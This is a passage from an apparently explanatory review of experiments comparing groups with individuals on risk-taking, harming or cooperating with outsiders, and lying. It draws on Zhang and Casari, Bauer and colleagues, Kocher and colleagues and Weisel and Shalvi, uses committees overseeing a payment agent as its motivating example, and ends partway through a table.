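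In *How groups reach agreement in risky choices*, Zhang and Casari (2009) found that groups were less cautious than individuals. They offered 120 Purdue University students choices between 50 tokens ($1.50) for certain and a gamble that paid 150 tokens ($4.50) or nothing. The chance of winning rose from zero to 70% in steps of five percentage points. A person indifferent to risk would start gambling at 35%, where the gamble is worth 52.5 tokens on average. Members of each three-person group saw each other's proposals, chatted for two minutes and then had three attempts to agree, earning nothing if they failed. In the eight lotteries where the gamble had the higher average return, groups chose it about 62% of the time and individuals about 57%.

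| Experiment | Discussion | If members disagreed | Groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shupp and Williams | Face to face | The group's bid was the average of members' bids | More cautious with risky lotteries, less cautious with safe ones |
| Baker and colleagues | Face to face | The majority decided | No difference between separate samples, but more cautious than their own members' average |
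| Masclet and colleagues | None | The computer chose at random | More cautious |
| Harrison and colleagues | None | The majority decided | No difference |
| Zhang and Casari | Two-minute chat | The group earned nothing | Slightly less cautious |

Part of the conflict comes from reducing each experiment to one overall result. *Violations of Betweenness and Choice Shifts* notes that in the first three experiments in the table, where groups and individuals differ, groups tend to be more cautious with relatively risky lotteries, and in two of the three they are bolder with relatively safe ones. Zhang and Casari's figures also fit this pattern. When the chance of winning was 40%, 21.7% of groups and 24.2% of individuals gambled. At 55%, 80% of groups and 68.3% of individuals did. Groups will therefore tend to look cautious in an experiment with many long shots and bold in one with many favourable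 gambles.

Majority voting alone would produce much of this pattern in Zhang and Casari's data. At a 55% chance of winning, 67.5% of members proposed the gamble before they chatted, so random groups of three voting by majority would choose it about 75% of the time. At a 40% chance, 26.7% proposed it, and majority voting would give about 18%. The groups' actual choices were fairly close to these predictions.

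Discussion slightly increased risk-taking. Members disagreed on 159 of the group decisions that Zhang and Casari analysed. The majority wanted the gamble in 79 of these cases and the group chose it in 87, a net gain of eight risky choices out of roughly 600 decisions. A minority was more likely to win when it proposed what a risk-neutral person would choose, and lone dissenters who wrote more were more likely to persuade the other two.

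Morone and Temerario tried to find which design feature explained the conflict. They had 300 students at a Spanish university answer the lottery questions used by Harrison and colleagues and by Zhang and Casari, first alone and then in groups of three. The groups talked face to face, without a time limit, until they agreed. The researchers also calculated what each group would have chosen by majority vote. With Zhang and Casari's lotteries, individuals chose the safe option 75.6% of the time, the calculated majorities 74.4% and the real groups 76%. Harrison and colleagues' lotteries showed no significant difference either. In a follow-up, *Group preferences over social risk* (2016), Morone and Temerario found that group size made no difference to risk aversion.

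After ruling out the lotteries and the voting rule as explanations, Morone and Temerario attributed Zhang and Casari's result to the threat of earning nothing. They suggest that cautious members accepted a gamble because it was better than no payment. That is possible, but they did not test the threat, and their experiment also differed from Zhang and Casari's in country, time limit and form of communication. The original data do not support the idea very well. If the threat caused the shift, we would expect the shift to be strongest in groups that had already failed to agree once. But risk-neutral proposals were significantly more likely to prevail only in groups that agreed at the first attempt.

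There is no good evidence that groups generally take more or less risk than individuals. The differences are small and depend on the odds, and the largest of these experiments found none. Groups did vary less than individuals, as they also did in the gift experiment, and this may matter more to a company choosing a steward.

### Choosing better risks

Groups may still be better at choosing which risks to take. For example, if two independent ventures are each equally likely to return two and a half times the investment or nothing, someone who puts €100 into one of them will have €125 on average and a 50% chance of losing everything. Splitting the money between the two gives the same average but only a 25% chance of losing everything, so an investor who does this is managing risk better without being more timid.

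Bettina Rockenbach, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Barbara Mathauschek had teams and individuals choose among investments. According to Kugler and colleagues, the teams accumulated significantly more expected value at a significantly lower total risk. Charness and Sutter add that teams and individuals in this experiment did not differ systematically in how often they violated expected utility theory, a formal standard of consistent choice.

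Matthias Sutter studied myopic loss aversion, in which people feel losses more strongly than gains and judge each gamble in isolation. For example, someone who feels losses two and a half times as strongly as gains would refuse a coin toss that wins €200 or loses €100, because it feels like 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25. Two tosses judged together have a 25% chance of winning €400, a 50% chance of winning €100 and a 25% chance of losing €200, which feels like 100 + 50 − 125 = +25. A myopic investor therefore turns down a series of good gambles by judging them one at a time. Sutter found that deciding in groups can reduce this bias, which for a steward would mean taking more risk, but for a sound reason.

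Real stewards seldom know the exact odds. Economists call a gamble with unknown probabilities ambiguous, and most people need extra reward to accept one. The few experiments on groups and ambiguity have produced conflicting results. Keller, Sarin and Sounderpandian found that groups became more cautious toward both known and unknown odds. Keck, Diecidue and Budescu found that groups came closer than individuals to treating ambiguous gambles neutrally. Brunette, Cabantous and Couture compared choices made alone with choices made in groups of three in *Are individuals more risk and ambiguity averse in a group environment* (2015). Kugler and colleagues, who reviewed that study before it was published, reported that it found no significant difference between the two.

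### When other people bear the loss

In the lottery experiments, group members risked their own winnings. But a company that lets an agent handle customers' money may impose risk on people who have no vote in the decision. Most of the evidence on such decisions comes from individuals who choose for themselves and somebody else.

Gary Charness and Matthew Jackson had people play the stag hunt, a game in which a risky choice pays well only if the other side makes it too. About a third of participants behaved differently when they were responsible for another person's pay, and nearly 90% of those took the less risky option. But Humphrey and Renner (2011), in *The social costs of responsibility*, found no evidence that responsibility for others' money affected choices between lotteries. Sutter found the reverse in an investment task, where people invested more when deciding for their group. Their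 choices did not differ significantly from those of groups that decided together, so having other people's money at stake may explain some of the apparent effect of group discussion.

Differences in what decision makers know about the other people could explain part of the disagreement. Harrison and colleagues found that participants became significantly more cautious when they knew the others' risk preferences. In Jagau and Offerman's experiment, participants who wanted to gamble but learned that most of their group preferred safety switched to the safe option in 67% of cases when their choice could bind the others, compared with 34% when it affected only their own pay. These figures come from small subsets of participants, but they suggest that people are more careful on behalf of others whose wishes they know.

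Having to answer for a decision does not always make people more cautious. Julius Pahlke, Sebastian Strasser and Ferdinand Vieider had people choose gambles for themselves and a powerless recipient. Some faced a chance of having to justify their choices to the recipient in person. This made them less loss-averse toward gambles that could win or lose money but would break even on average, which brought their choices closer to the standard theory of rational choice.

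None of these experiments let a group keep the gains from a gamble while outsiders bore the losses, and none tested rare disasters. The lowest probability in Shupp and Williams's experiment was 10%, and the lowest above zero in Zhang and Casari's was 5%. In both, an unlucky participant lost only a chance to win a few dollars. Experimenters cannot impose ruinous losses on participants, and work since 2020 has added little on either rare disasters or losses borne by outsiders.

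How safely a group uses a powerful tool also depends on how much weight it gives to other people's losses, not only on its attitude to its own risks. Suppose skipping a check on a payment agent saves a company €1,000 a month but creates a one in 1,000 chance each month of costing its customers €10 million. The expected cost to customers is €10,000 a month. A risk-neutral group would skip the check if it counted only the company's money, but would keep it if it counted customers' losses as its own.

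## How do groups treat people outside the group?

The clearest test of a group's regard for outsiders is whether it harms them when it could profit by doing so. Experimenters have most often used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side can gain by imposing a larger loss on the other. *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which two players start with €8 each, and each can gain €2 by making the other lose €4. The table gives the first player's final amount, then the second player's.

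| | Second player leaves the money | Second player takes |
|---|---|---|
| First player leaves the money | €8, €8 | €4, €10 |
| First player takes | €10, €4 | €6, €6 |

Taking earns a player €2 more whatever the other does, so game theory predicts that both will take. But half of the money taken is lost, so if both take, they each finish with €6 instead of €8. Psychologists call taking "defecting" or "competing", and leaving the money "cooperating".

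Chester Insko, John Schopler and their colleagues compared groups playing against groups with individuals playing against individuals. In nearly all of their studies, groups defected more often, a difference they named the discontinuity effect. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons from games in which the two sides' interests partly conflict and found groups generally more competitive. Kosuke Takemura and Masaki Yuki found the same in Japan.

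Groups can be much less cooperative with outsiders than individuals are. In *Anti-Social Behavior in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2018) had 2,309 adolescents play a prisoner's dilemma at school, either alone or in groups of three classmates. In Slovakia, individuals defected 67% of the time and groups 82%. In Uganda, the figures were 57% and 79%. If three members voted independently, each choosing to defect as often as individuals do, majority voting would lead groups to defect about 75% of the time in Slovakia and 60% in Uganda. This would account for roughly half of the difference in Slovakia but very little of it in Uganda.

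Morgan and Tindale found a clearer departure from the aggregation benchmark. According to Kugler and colleagues, a single member who wanted to defect brought the whole group along in more than half of cases, although a lone defector would always lose under majority rule.

Wildschut and colleagues found that the gap between groups and individuals is wider when the conflict of interest is severe, when members make one group decision instead of deciding separately, and when the two sides can talk before choosing. Talking probably widens the gap because it helps individuals a great deal and groups less, since groups don't trust what the other side tells them. The gap is smaller when the experimenter makes the opponent reciprocate, answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. A committee may therefore treat a supplier better if the supplier can respond in kind next month.

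### Greed, fear and anonymity

Insko, Schopler and their colleagues proposed that groups are greedier than individuals because members support each other in acting selfishly. A manager who would be embarrassed to delay a supplier's payment may feel better about it when two colleagues agree that the company comes first. They also proposed that groups are more fearful, meaning that they expect the other side to be greedy and want to protect themselves. A third possible cause is reduced identifiability, since a member of a group can hide behind the joint decision. Wildschut and others found that groups compete more when a majority vote merges the members' choices, so that nobody can trace the result to one person.

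The prisoner's dilemma cannot separate greed from fear because both are reasons to defect. In the payoff table above, a greedy player takes in order to get €10 instead of €8 from someone who cooperates. A fearful player takes in order to finish with €6 instead of €4 against someone who defects. Garza, Becker and Kugler therefore compared the prisoner's dilemma with two other games, Chicken and the stag hunt. Changing one payoff at a time turns the first game into each of the others:

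| | If the other player leaves your money | If the other player takes | Reason to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Leave: €8. Take: €10 | Leave: €4. Take: €6 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | Leave: €8. Take: €10 | Leave: €4. Take: €2 | Greed only |
| Stag hunt | Leave: €8. Take: €7 | Leave: €4. Take: €6 | Fear only |

Groups were more competitive than individuals in all three games. The effect was about equally large in Chicken and the stag hunt, and significantly larger in the prisoner's dilemma. Groups therefore seem to be both greedier and more fearful. Greed is the only one of these motives that favors competing in Chicken, and fear is the only one that does in the stag hunt. In each game the other motive favors cooperating, which strengthens the evidence. In Chicken, for example, a player who expects the other side to take should give way, so extra fear should have made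 groups less competitive.

Most of these experiments set groups against groups, but a committee that controls a payment agent will often deal with a single customer or a small supplier. Wildschut, Insko and Brad Pinter found the most competition between two groups, the least between two individuals, and an intermediate amount when a group faced an individual. Morgan and Tindale found no difference between facing a group and facing an individual. In Slovakia, Bauer and colleagues found that groups of adolescents behaved similarly whether they played against groups or individuals. An outsider who faces a committee alone probably cannot count on gentler treatment than a group would receive.

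### Bargaining, trust and shared resources

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer as little as possible. In experiments, individuals offer about 40% on average, and responders often reject offers below 30%. Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv found that groups of three demanded about 10 percentage points more for themselves than individuals did. Christopher Robert and Peter Carnevale also found that groups made lower offers, and that the best predictor of a group's offer was the offer its most competitive member would have made. When members later played alone, their offers stayed low.

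Groups may offer less because they are often better than individuals at working out what the responder will accept, so these results do not prove that groups care less about the other side.

The trust game is closer to a steward's situation, because the second player holds money sent by the first and need not return any of it. James Cox found that groups sent about as much as individuals when they played first but returned significantly less when they played second. Tamar Kugler, Bornstein, Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter found that groups of three sent significantly less than individuals but, as Charness and Sutter report, returned only slightly less on average. Kugler's team concluded that groups are less trusting but just as trustworthy. Fei Song, like Cox, found that groups returned less than individuals.

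Kugler and her co-authors also asked players how much they expected to get back. Groups expected less than individuals did, which fits the idea that groups are more fearful. Yet first players sent about as much to groups as to individuals. If groups do return less, the people who send them money do not seem to take that into account.

The centipede game tests whether two players can build up a shared gain over several turns. Suppose the first player can stop the game with €4, leaving €1 for the second, or pass. If the first passes, the second can stop with €8, leaving €2 for the first, or also pass, which ends the game with €16 for the first player and €4 for the second. Both get more if they both pass than if the first player stops immediately. But a selfish second player would stop to get €8 instead of €4, and a first player who foresees this would stop immediately to get €4 instead of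 €2.

In experiments by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, individuals stopped at the first opportunity in only 37 of 662 games. Bornstein, Kugler and Anthony Ziegelmeyer found that groups stopped significantly earlier than individuals, which meant giving up more of the possible gain. They also ran a version in which the total never grew. Passing could not benefit both players in that version, so anyone who passed was being generous or making a mistake. Groups were less generous and made fewer mistakes, which supports both a favourable and an unfavourable view of them.

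Joris Gillet, Arthur Schram and Joep Sonnemans studied a resource that, like a fish stock, runs down if people take too much too early. Groups were less short-sighted than individuals when each decision maker had its own resource, but they competed harder than individuals when several users shared one. By the same logic, a committee might ration its own company's budget sensibly but drain one it shares with other firms.

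Some experiments do not fit the pattern. Ronald Bosman, Heike Hennig-Schmidt and Frans van Winden used a game in which one player decides how much of another's money to take, and the other can respond by destroying the money before it is taken. Groups and individuals behaved alike. Wieland Müller and Fangfang Tan had two firms choose how much to produce, one after the other. When groups ran the firm that moved first, they produced less than individuals did and less than a selfish player should have, which left more of the market to their competitor.

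### Do groups give less to people who have no say?

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result, so the divider doesn't have to worry about how the other player will respond. If groups give less than individuals in this game, the natural explanation is that they are more selfish.

Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui compared individuals with pairs. Kugler and colleagues describe the result as a tendency for groups to be more generous, but Charness and Sutter report that the difference was not significant. The evidence is clearer that when two partners had made different choices alone, the more generous one had more influence on what the pair gave. By contrast, Wolfgang Luhan, Kocher and Sutter found that groups of three gave almost 40% less than individuals.

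Luhan and his co-authors argued that their design gave members more cover for selfishness than Cason and Mui's did. Cason and Mui used pairs, so each member had only one colleague to hide behind or to encourage selfishness. The pairs also talked face to face, while Luhan's groups used computer chat. Cason and Mui's experimenters called each pair to the front of the room for payment, so everybody could see who they were. The two experiments differed in so many ways that it is impossible to say which difference mattered most.

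In *How Does Group-Decision Making Affect Subsequent Individual Behavior?*, Doerrenberg and Feldhaus (2023) compared individuals with pairs who communicated through anonymous chat. For each of their 282 participants in Cologne, they set aside €6 for an outside association. Participants could take up to €5 of it for themselves, and each euro they took cost the association €1.20. Pairs took an average of €3.12 per member and individuals took €2.92, a difference that could easily be chance. Two other recent experiments they cite also found no difference. Anonymity therefore does not seem to be enough to make pairs more selfish. However, people who decided alone had five minutes to write about their reasons, which gave them as much time to reflect as the pairs had. This may have removed a difference that other experiments would pick up.

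Doerrenberg and Feldhaus also varied what participants knew about the recipient. Half learned that it was a local charity for children with cancer, while the rest learned only that it was an association, a term that in Germany also covers groups such as sports clubs and pigeon breeders' societies.

| Average amount taken | Children's cancer charity | Unspecified association |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | €2.19 | €3.73 |
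| Pairs, per member | €2.39 | €3.87 |

Both individuals and pairs took about €1.50 less when they knew about the charity, a reduction more than seven times the difference between individuals and pairs. Part of this reduction must come from sympathy for sick children rather than from knowing who would lose the money. Still, it suggests that what decision-makers know about the people they affect may matter more than whether they decide alone or as a group.

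Afterwards, each participant could privately donate some of a €4 attendance fee to the same recipient. Those who had decided in pairs gave an average of 49 cents, and those who had decided alone gave 30 cents. The 29 people who had first proposed taking less than their pair eventually took gave the most, an average of €1.05, compared with 44 cents from members whose first proposal matched the pair's decision. Doerrenberg and Feldhaus suggest that the 29 were making amends. They were probably more generous people to begin with, but this would not explain why group members gave more overall, because assignment to the two conditions was random. Luhan and his co-authors had found that members of less generous groups also gave less when they later decided alone, so people do not always make up for a selfish group decision.

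### When groups do better for everyone

Sometimes the best outcome for a group is also best for outsiders. Suppose four companies connect their payment systems, and the one with the weakest security determines how safe all four are. Every company gains if all four invest in security, but one that invests alone wastes its money. In a coordination game like this, the difficulty is being confident that the others will do their part. Francesco Feri, Bernd Irlenbusch and Sutter studied six such games. Teams coordinated much more efficiently than individuals and earned more as a result.

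Competition can also be less wasteful when groups make the decisions. In a Tullock contest, each side spends money to improve its chance of winning a prize, and nobody gets the money back. Individuals tend to spend far too much. Roman Sheremeta and Jingjing Zhang found that groups overspent less. Groups didn't need to care about their rivals to do this, since a side that wastes less keeps more of its own money. Its rivals also keep more because they no longer have to match the spending.

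The success of teams in coordination games seems to conflict with the stag hunt result, where groups cooperated less than individuals even though mutual cooperation paid best. Experience may explain the difference. The teams in the coordination games played repeatedly and could learn whether others would do their part, and groups tend to learn faster than individuals. Repetition also seems to help groups cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooper and Kagel reported in 2022 that groups cooperated more than individuals in a repeated version, though Cason and Mui found no difference in 2019 in a repeated version where chance sometimes reversed a player's choice.

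Uncertainty can also reverse the discontinuity effect. In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther found the usual effect when payoffs were certain, but groups cooperated more than individuals when outcomes depended partly on chance. They suggest that members wanted to avoid guilt and blame, and that greed, fear and the power to persuade colleagues were weaker when chance was involved. This is encouraging for groups as stewards, because stewards' decisions more often create a risk of harm than a certain loss.

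### Harm that brings no gain

A group that defects in the prisoner's dilemma may only want the money. To test whether groups are also more hostile than individuals, experimenters use the joy-of-destruction game, in which harming the other player costs money, so a purely selfish player would never do it. In the 2018 experiment, adolescents in Slovakia started with €2 each and could pay 20 cents to destroy €1 of the other side's money. The Ugandan version used the same proportions.

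In Slovakia, adolescents deciding alone chose destruction 32% of the time, and groups chose it 42% of the time. In Uganda, the figures were 53% and 59%. If group members had voted independently, making the same choices they would make alone, majority rule would have produced rates of about 24% in Slovakia and 54% in Uganda, so Slovak groups would have been less destructive than individuals. Before the discussion, each member privately recorded what they wanted the group to do, and these preferences were already more destructive than the choices of people who decided alone. Bauer and colleagues therefore attributed most of the increase to being in a group rather than to what members said to each other.

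Fear can also lead people to harm others. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) describes an experiment by Klaus Abbink and Thomas de Haan in which players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to retaliate. Nobody used this power when only one player had it, but the destruction rate was 77.8% when both did. Fear cannot fully explain the adolescents' behaviour, however, because groups were also more willing than individuals to harm a counterpart who had chosen not to harm them.

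Bauer and colleagues concluded in 2018 that groups differ from individuals mainly in being more anti-social, and less in being more selfish. Their Ugandan figures support this less well than they appear to. They classified any decision maker who harmed the other side in both games as anti-social, which described 39% of individuals and 54% of groups. But the rate of destruction was only six percentage points higher among groups. Much of the 15-point difference must therefore come from groups being more likely to take money in the prisoner's dilemma, where taking is profitable.

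In later experiments, the same researchers tried to find out which feature of a group encourages hostility. They gave 795 Slovak university students €10 each and let them pay 50 cents to destroy €5 of someone else's money. The rates below are for decisions in which the students knew the other side had left their money alone, so they had no reason to fear the other side or seek revenge.

| How the decision was made | Share choosing destruction |
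|---|---|
| One person decided alone | 4% |
| Three strangers chose secretly, and one choice, drawn at random, counted for all | 13% |
| The same, but members saw each other's choices | 7% |
| Three people discussed the choice and decided together | 2% |

When group members chose in secret from one another, the rate of destruction tripled, and making their choices visible removed much of the increase. Bauer and colleagues concluded that a group can give cover to people who already feel an urge to do harm, because nobody can tell whose choice caused it. The increase occurred only when members chose separately, although Jeon and Mago cite these experiments as evidence that group decision-making can increase destruction. Students who had to agree on a decision chose destruction about as rarely as individuals did. Even among the few groups where most members had earlier chosen destruction, 89%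 decided against it after talking.

Discussion seems to have moved the students toward whatever paid best rather than making them kinder in general. That meant less destruction in one game but more taking in the prisoner's dilemma. There, 46% of those choosing secretly within a group took money from a cooperative counterpart, and this rose to 55% when groups decided together. The joint decisions always came last, though, so practice may account for some of the change.

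It is not clear why joint decisions increased destruction among adolescents but not among university students. Age is a plausible reason. When facing a counterpart who had done them no harm, 29% of Slovak adolescents deciding alone chose destruction, compared with 4% of the students, so someone who wants to do harm is much more likely to find an ally in a group of teenagers. Another possible reason is that the adolescents were deciding with classmates they saw every day.

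Two online experiments tested the effect of secrecy on Slovak adults. In the first, with 4,243 people, 13% chose destruction when deciding alone and 21% when they were one of three anonymous members whose choice might count for the group. The survey company did not assign people to these conditions entirely at random, but the two sets of participants were similar in every characteristic the researchers measured. In the second experiment, people could also pay to help the other person, who had no power to harm them. In that experiment, 3.3% chose destruction alone and 5.2% in a group, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Hostility may be rarer when people can help as well as harm, although the two samples also differed in other ways. Neither experiment let group members talk, so the students' joint decisions are probably a better guide to how a committee would behave if its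 members had to agree.

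## Do groups lie more than individuals?

The rules of the prisoner's dilemma allow a player to take money. Lying breaks a rule, so it is closer to what a steward does when putting a false figure in the accounts. Economists usually study lying with a die. In a task that Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi introduced, participants roll a die in private and report the result. Reporting a 1 to 5 earns that many points, and reporting a 6 earns nothing. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but if a third of participants report a 5, twice the share expected from a fair die, some of them must have lied.

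With private dice, groups might lie more just because their lies are easier to disguise. In *I Lie?*, Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2016) tried to rule this out by showing participants a die roll on video and recording which video each one saw. Participants were told to report the number in the video, but their pay depended only on the number they entered. Each point was worth €2, so someone who saw a 2 could earn €4 by reporting it honestly or €10 by entering a 5.

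In the experiment, 273 people in Munich took part in three rounds. Everybody decided alone in the first and third rounds. In the second, 39 people decided alone again, while the rest formed groups of three. Group members saw the same video and could chat anonymously for up to five minutes before each privately entered a number. Half of the groups had common pay, which meant that nobody earned anything unless all three members entered the same number. In the other half, each member's pay depended only on their own entry, so only the chat distinguished them from people deciding alone.

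In the first round, between 31% and 41% of participants lied in each condition, and the differences could easily be due to chance. In the second round, 61.5% of those deciding alone lied, compared with 89.7% of those in groups with common pay and 86.3% of those in groups with separate pay. Nearly all the liars entered a 5. Kocher and colleagues gave the name "dishonesty shift" to this increase in lying when people decide in a group instead of alone.

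Since 61.5% of people lied when alone, majority voting by itself would lead about 67% of three-person groups to lie. The researchers also combined people who had decided alone into imaginary groups of three, and 26 of the 39 groups (67%) had a majority who lied. Majority voting therefore explains only about five points of the 28-percentage-point gap in lying between individuals and groups with common pay. It explains none of the gap for groups with separate pay, because each member's entry counted only for that member. Those groups therefore offer the clearest evidence that talking changed what people did.

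Even people who always decided alone lied more as the experiment went on. Their rate of lying rose from 31% in the first round to 61.5% in the second and 72% in the third. In the third round, 82% of people who had been in groups with common pay lied, as did 85% of those from groups with separate pay, but neither figure was significantly higher than 72%. Groups may partly speed up a change that individuals make more slowly. If so, a committee and a lone manager who file the same report every month could end up about equally dishonest.

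Talking also gives people time to think up excuses. To test whether this could explain why groups lie more, Kocher and colleagues had another 39 people decide alone after spending up to five minutes writing down their thoughts. About 67% of them lied, still significantly less than in the groups. Even if each group member lied at this slightly higher rate, majority voting would lead groups to lie only 74% of the time.

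### What group members said to each other

Some groups consisted entirely of people who had been honest in the first round. With common pay, 11 of these 12 groups lied. With separate pay, 79% of the members lied. These figures are a little misleading because some of the "honest" people had seen a 5 in the first round and had no reason to lie. When they are left out, five of six groups with common pay lied, as did 67% of the members of seven groups with separate pay. At least 12 of the 27 honest people who stayed alone must also have lied in the second round. Still, a group's make-up mattered little. With common pay, groups of three previously honest people lied about as often as groups with two previous liars.

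The chats averaged 17 messages and less than three minutes. Research assistants who did not know the purpose of the study classified the arguments. Members explicitly argued for lying in 40 of the 78 groups and for honesty in only 19. The usual argument for lying was that it paid better. Other members claimed to be unsure what the task required, with remarks such as "I thought we should enter the number we want to enter". Groups that talked this way had done no worse on questions testing whether they understood the instructions, so the confusion was probably often an excuse.

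Groups lied less when somebody argued for honesty, but the arguments may not have been the cause, since a group in which someone defends honesty may have been more honest to begin with. In 32 of the 78 groups, nobody argued for either honesty or lying. Only eight of the 78 had an honest majority, so at least 24 of those 32 groups must have lied without anyone offering a reason. Apparently it was enough for one person to suggest a 5 and for the others to go along.

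Talking also changed what people thought of others. Before the second round and again after the third, participants guessed how people in an earlier die-rolling experiment had reported their rolls, and they earned more for accurate guesses. Among people who always decided alone, their estimate of the share who had reported a 5 rose by 13 percentage points. It rose by 36 points among members of groups with common pay and by 31 points among those with separate pay. Both guesses were about the same past experiment, so only participants' view of other people could have changed.

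People who have just lied may like to believe that everyone lies, which could explain some of the increase. It can't explain most of it, because nearly three quarters of those who decided alone had also lied by the end, and their estimates changed much less. Group members seem to have learned from each other that lying was normal. Someone reluctant to enter a false payment in the accounts may be less so after learning that two colleagues see nothing unusual in it.

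### Lying for a partner

People can find out what a colleague will accept without talking. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, paired students in Germany who could communicate only through the numbers they reported. The first player privately rolled a die and typed in a number. The second player saw this number, rolled another die and also reported a number. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, so a double 6 paid each of them €6. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds and was paid for one of them.

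The 20 pairs in this condition reported doubles in 81.5% of rounds, compared with the one in six expected from honest rolls. The first players reported an average roll of 5.0, compared with an expected 3.5, so both first and second players were lying. Half of the second players reported a double in all 20 rounds. The chance of an honest pair rolling 20 doubles in a row is about three in ten thousand trillion.

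Another 36 students each played both roles, with the same two chances to lie and the same prize, and reported doubles 55% of the time. The researchers also varied the second player's pay while leaving the first player's unchanged.

| Second player's pay | Average doubles in 20 rounds | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the double | 16.3 | 81.5% |
| €6 for any double | 15.3 | 76.5% |
| €1 for any double | 12.2 | 61% |
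| €1 whether or not there was a double | 8.3 | 41.5% |
| *One person playing both roles* | *11.0* | *55%* |
| *Expected from honest players* | *3.3* | *16.7%* |

These percentages include real doubles. If nobody reported a real double as a miss, second players with an equal share of the prize reported about 78% of their misses as doubles, compared with 46% for people playing alone. Majority voting cannot explain the difference, because the second player alone decided whether to report a double.

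Second players on a fixed €1 gained nothing by lying, but they still reported about 30% of their misses as doubles, which paid only their partner, so some of the lying was meant to help the partner. Giving the first player the fixed pay instead had nearly the same effect, even though second players could then earn as much from a double as when both partners were paid for doubles. People seem to have been most willing to lie when the lie paid both partners.

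Partners also influenced each other. Five of the 20 first players in the main condition reported a 6 in every round, and all five had partners who reported a double every time. Only five of the other 15 second players did so. A long run of sixes is hard to mistake for luck, so a partner can take it as an invitation to lie. These are very small numbers, but Weisel and Shalvi found a similar pattern among 236 students in England. Second players on fixed pay again reported fewer doubles. Doubling all the prizes made no difference.

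Common pay made little difference in the Munich groups, where members could ask each other what they wanted to do. It may matter more when people can't talk, because each can infer from their equal share of the prize what the other would like. Suppose one manager records how much a payment agent has saved the company and a second manager confirms the figure. If both receive a bonus based on it, the second has a financial reason to confirm whatever the first wrote. Paying the second manager a fixed salary would remove that reason, but not the wish to help a colleague.

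### How much do groups lie on average?

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, combined the results of 123 experimental conditions in which groups could profit by lying. Altogether, 10,923 people made 87,771 decisions in 21 different tasks. To compare a die roll with a quiz, the researchers calculated a standardised group report, on which 0% means honest reporting and 100% means the most profitable lie. When a group reports more than honesty would give, its score is

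(reported earnings − honest earnings) ÷ (highest possible earnings − honest earnings).

In the Munich task, a group that sees a 3 and reports a 4 scores (4 − 3) ÷ (5 − 3), or 50%. With private dice, the formula uses an honest group's average earnings instead of the number seen. An honest pair in the doubles task earns about €0.58 a round, so a pair reporting a double 4 scores (4 − 0.58) ÷ (6 − 0.58), or 63%. The pair gets this score even if both players really rolled a 4, so with private dice the measure is useful only as an average over many reports.

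The average across all conditions was 35.6%, meaning that groups earned about that share of what Scientific American called "the extra profits available to them" beyond what honesty would have paid. Leib and colleagues also gave averages for three ways of making the decision.

| How the group reports | Average standardised group report |
|---|---|
| Members agree on one report | 45.5% |
| Members make separate reports at the same time | 25.3% |
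| Members report one after another | 37.9% |

None of these figures, including the 35.6% average, shows whether groups lie more than individuals, because the meta-analysis included only conditions in which people belonged to groups. Leib and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including the one on doubles, for the claim that people lie more together than alone.

The results also ranged from almost no lying in some conditions to 95.9% in another. An estimated 96.7% of the variation reflected real differences between conditions rather than chance. Results varied even within the doubles task. Across 32 conditions in which both partners shared the prize equally, second players reported doubles 52% of the time, compared with 81.5% in the original experiment. Some of those conditions tested ways of changing how much people lied, so 52% isn't a clean replication rate, but it does suggest that the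 original pairs were unusually dishonest.

*Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the research blog Data Colada, describes the danger of averaging such different experiments. It examines a separate meta-analysis of lying by individuals, which reported that 52% of people lied in die-roll tasks and 30% in coin-flip tasks. One study in the coin-flip category offered people a chocolate for reporting the right colour. It ran in 16 countries under three conditions, so it entered the average 48 times. Only 18% of people lied for the chocolate, perhaps because many did not want it. Counting the study once would have raised the coin-flip average from 30% to 35%.

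The die-roll category also included unusual samples, such as 12 Franciscan nuns who showed no sign of lying for profit. Another study in the coin-flip category actually used a die. It let participants choose between a game that made cheating possible and a better-paid game that did not. Everyone who chose the first game cheated, so the meta-analysis recorded 100% dishonesty, even though fewer than half of the participants chose that game. Joe and colleagues argued that an average over such studies mostly reflects which experiments researchers happened to run.

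The reply to these criticisms said that the percentage of liars was not the meta-analysis's main measure. It accepted that two conditions were miscoded and that the study with the choice of games should have been left out. After correcting these errors and adjusting for several of the other problems, it still found 50% lying in die-roll tasks and 30% in coin-flip tasks. It agreed that controlled experiments were the best way to find out why, and that meta-analyses "rarely offer definitive results and final answers".

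Their reply shows that the gap was not an arithmetic error, but it doesn't establish that dice make people lie, because the participants and prizes also differed between the two kinds of task.

The averages for groups have a similar weakness. Of the 37 conditions in which members made separate reports at the same time, 17 came from a single study, where people could exaggerate how many number puzzles they had solved. Those 17 averaged only 8.6%, so the other 20 must have averaged roughly 40%, about the same as when members reported one after another. The table therefore doesn't show that separate reports make groups more honest. Experiments that randomly assign similar people to do the same task alone or together provide better evidence on whether groups lie more than individuals.

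### When a charity pays for the lie

In both the Munich and doubles experiments, the money for a successful lie came from the researchers' budget, and participants may not have thought they were hurting anyone. In *Are groups always more dishonest than individuals?* (2022), Castillo, Choo and Grimm first repeated the Munich experiment at another German university. They used groups of three with common pay, and people who decided alone had five minutes to write down their thoughts. Then they ran a version in which every euro a participant earned came out of a €10 donation to a local charity whose members entertain children in hospital as clowns. Someone who saw a 2 and entered a 5 now took €6 from the charity. In a third version, the charity also received an anonymous record of the die rolls, reports and chats.

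The table gives the share who reported more than they had seen, along with the aggregation benchmark for groups of three that vote by majority.

| Who bore the cost | Alone | Majority benchmark | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
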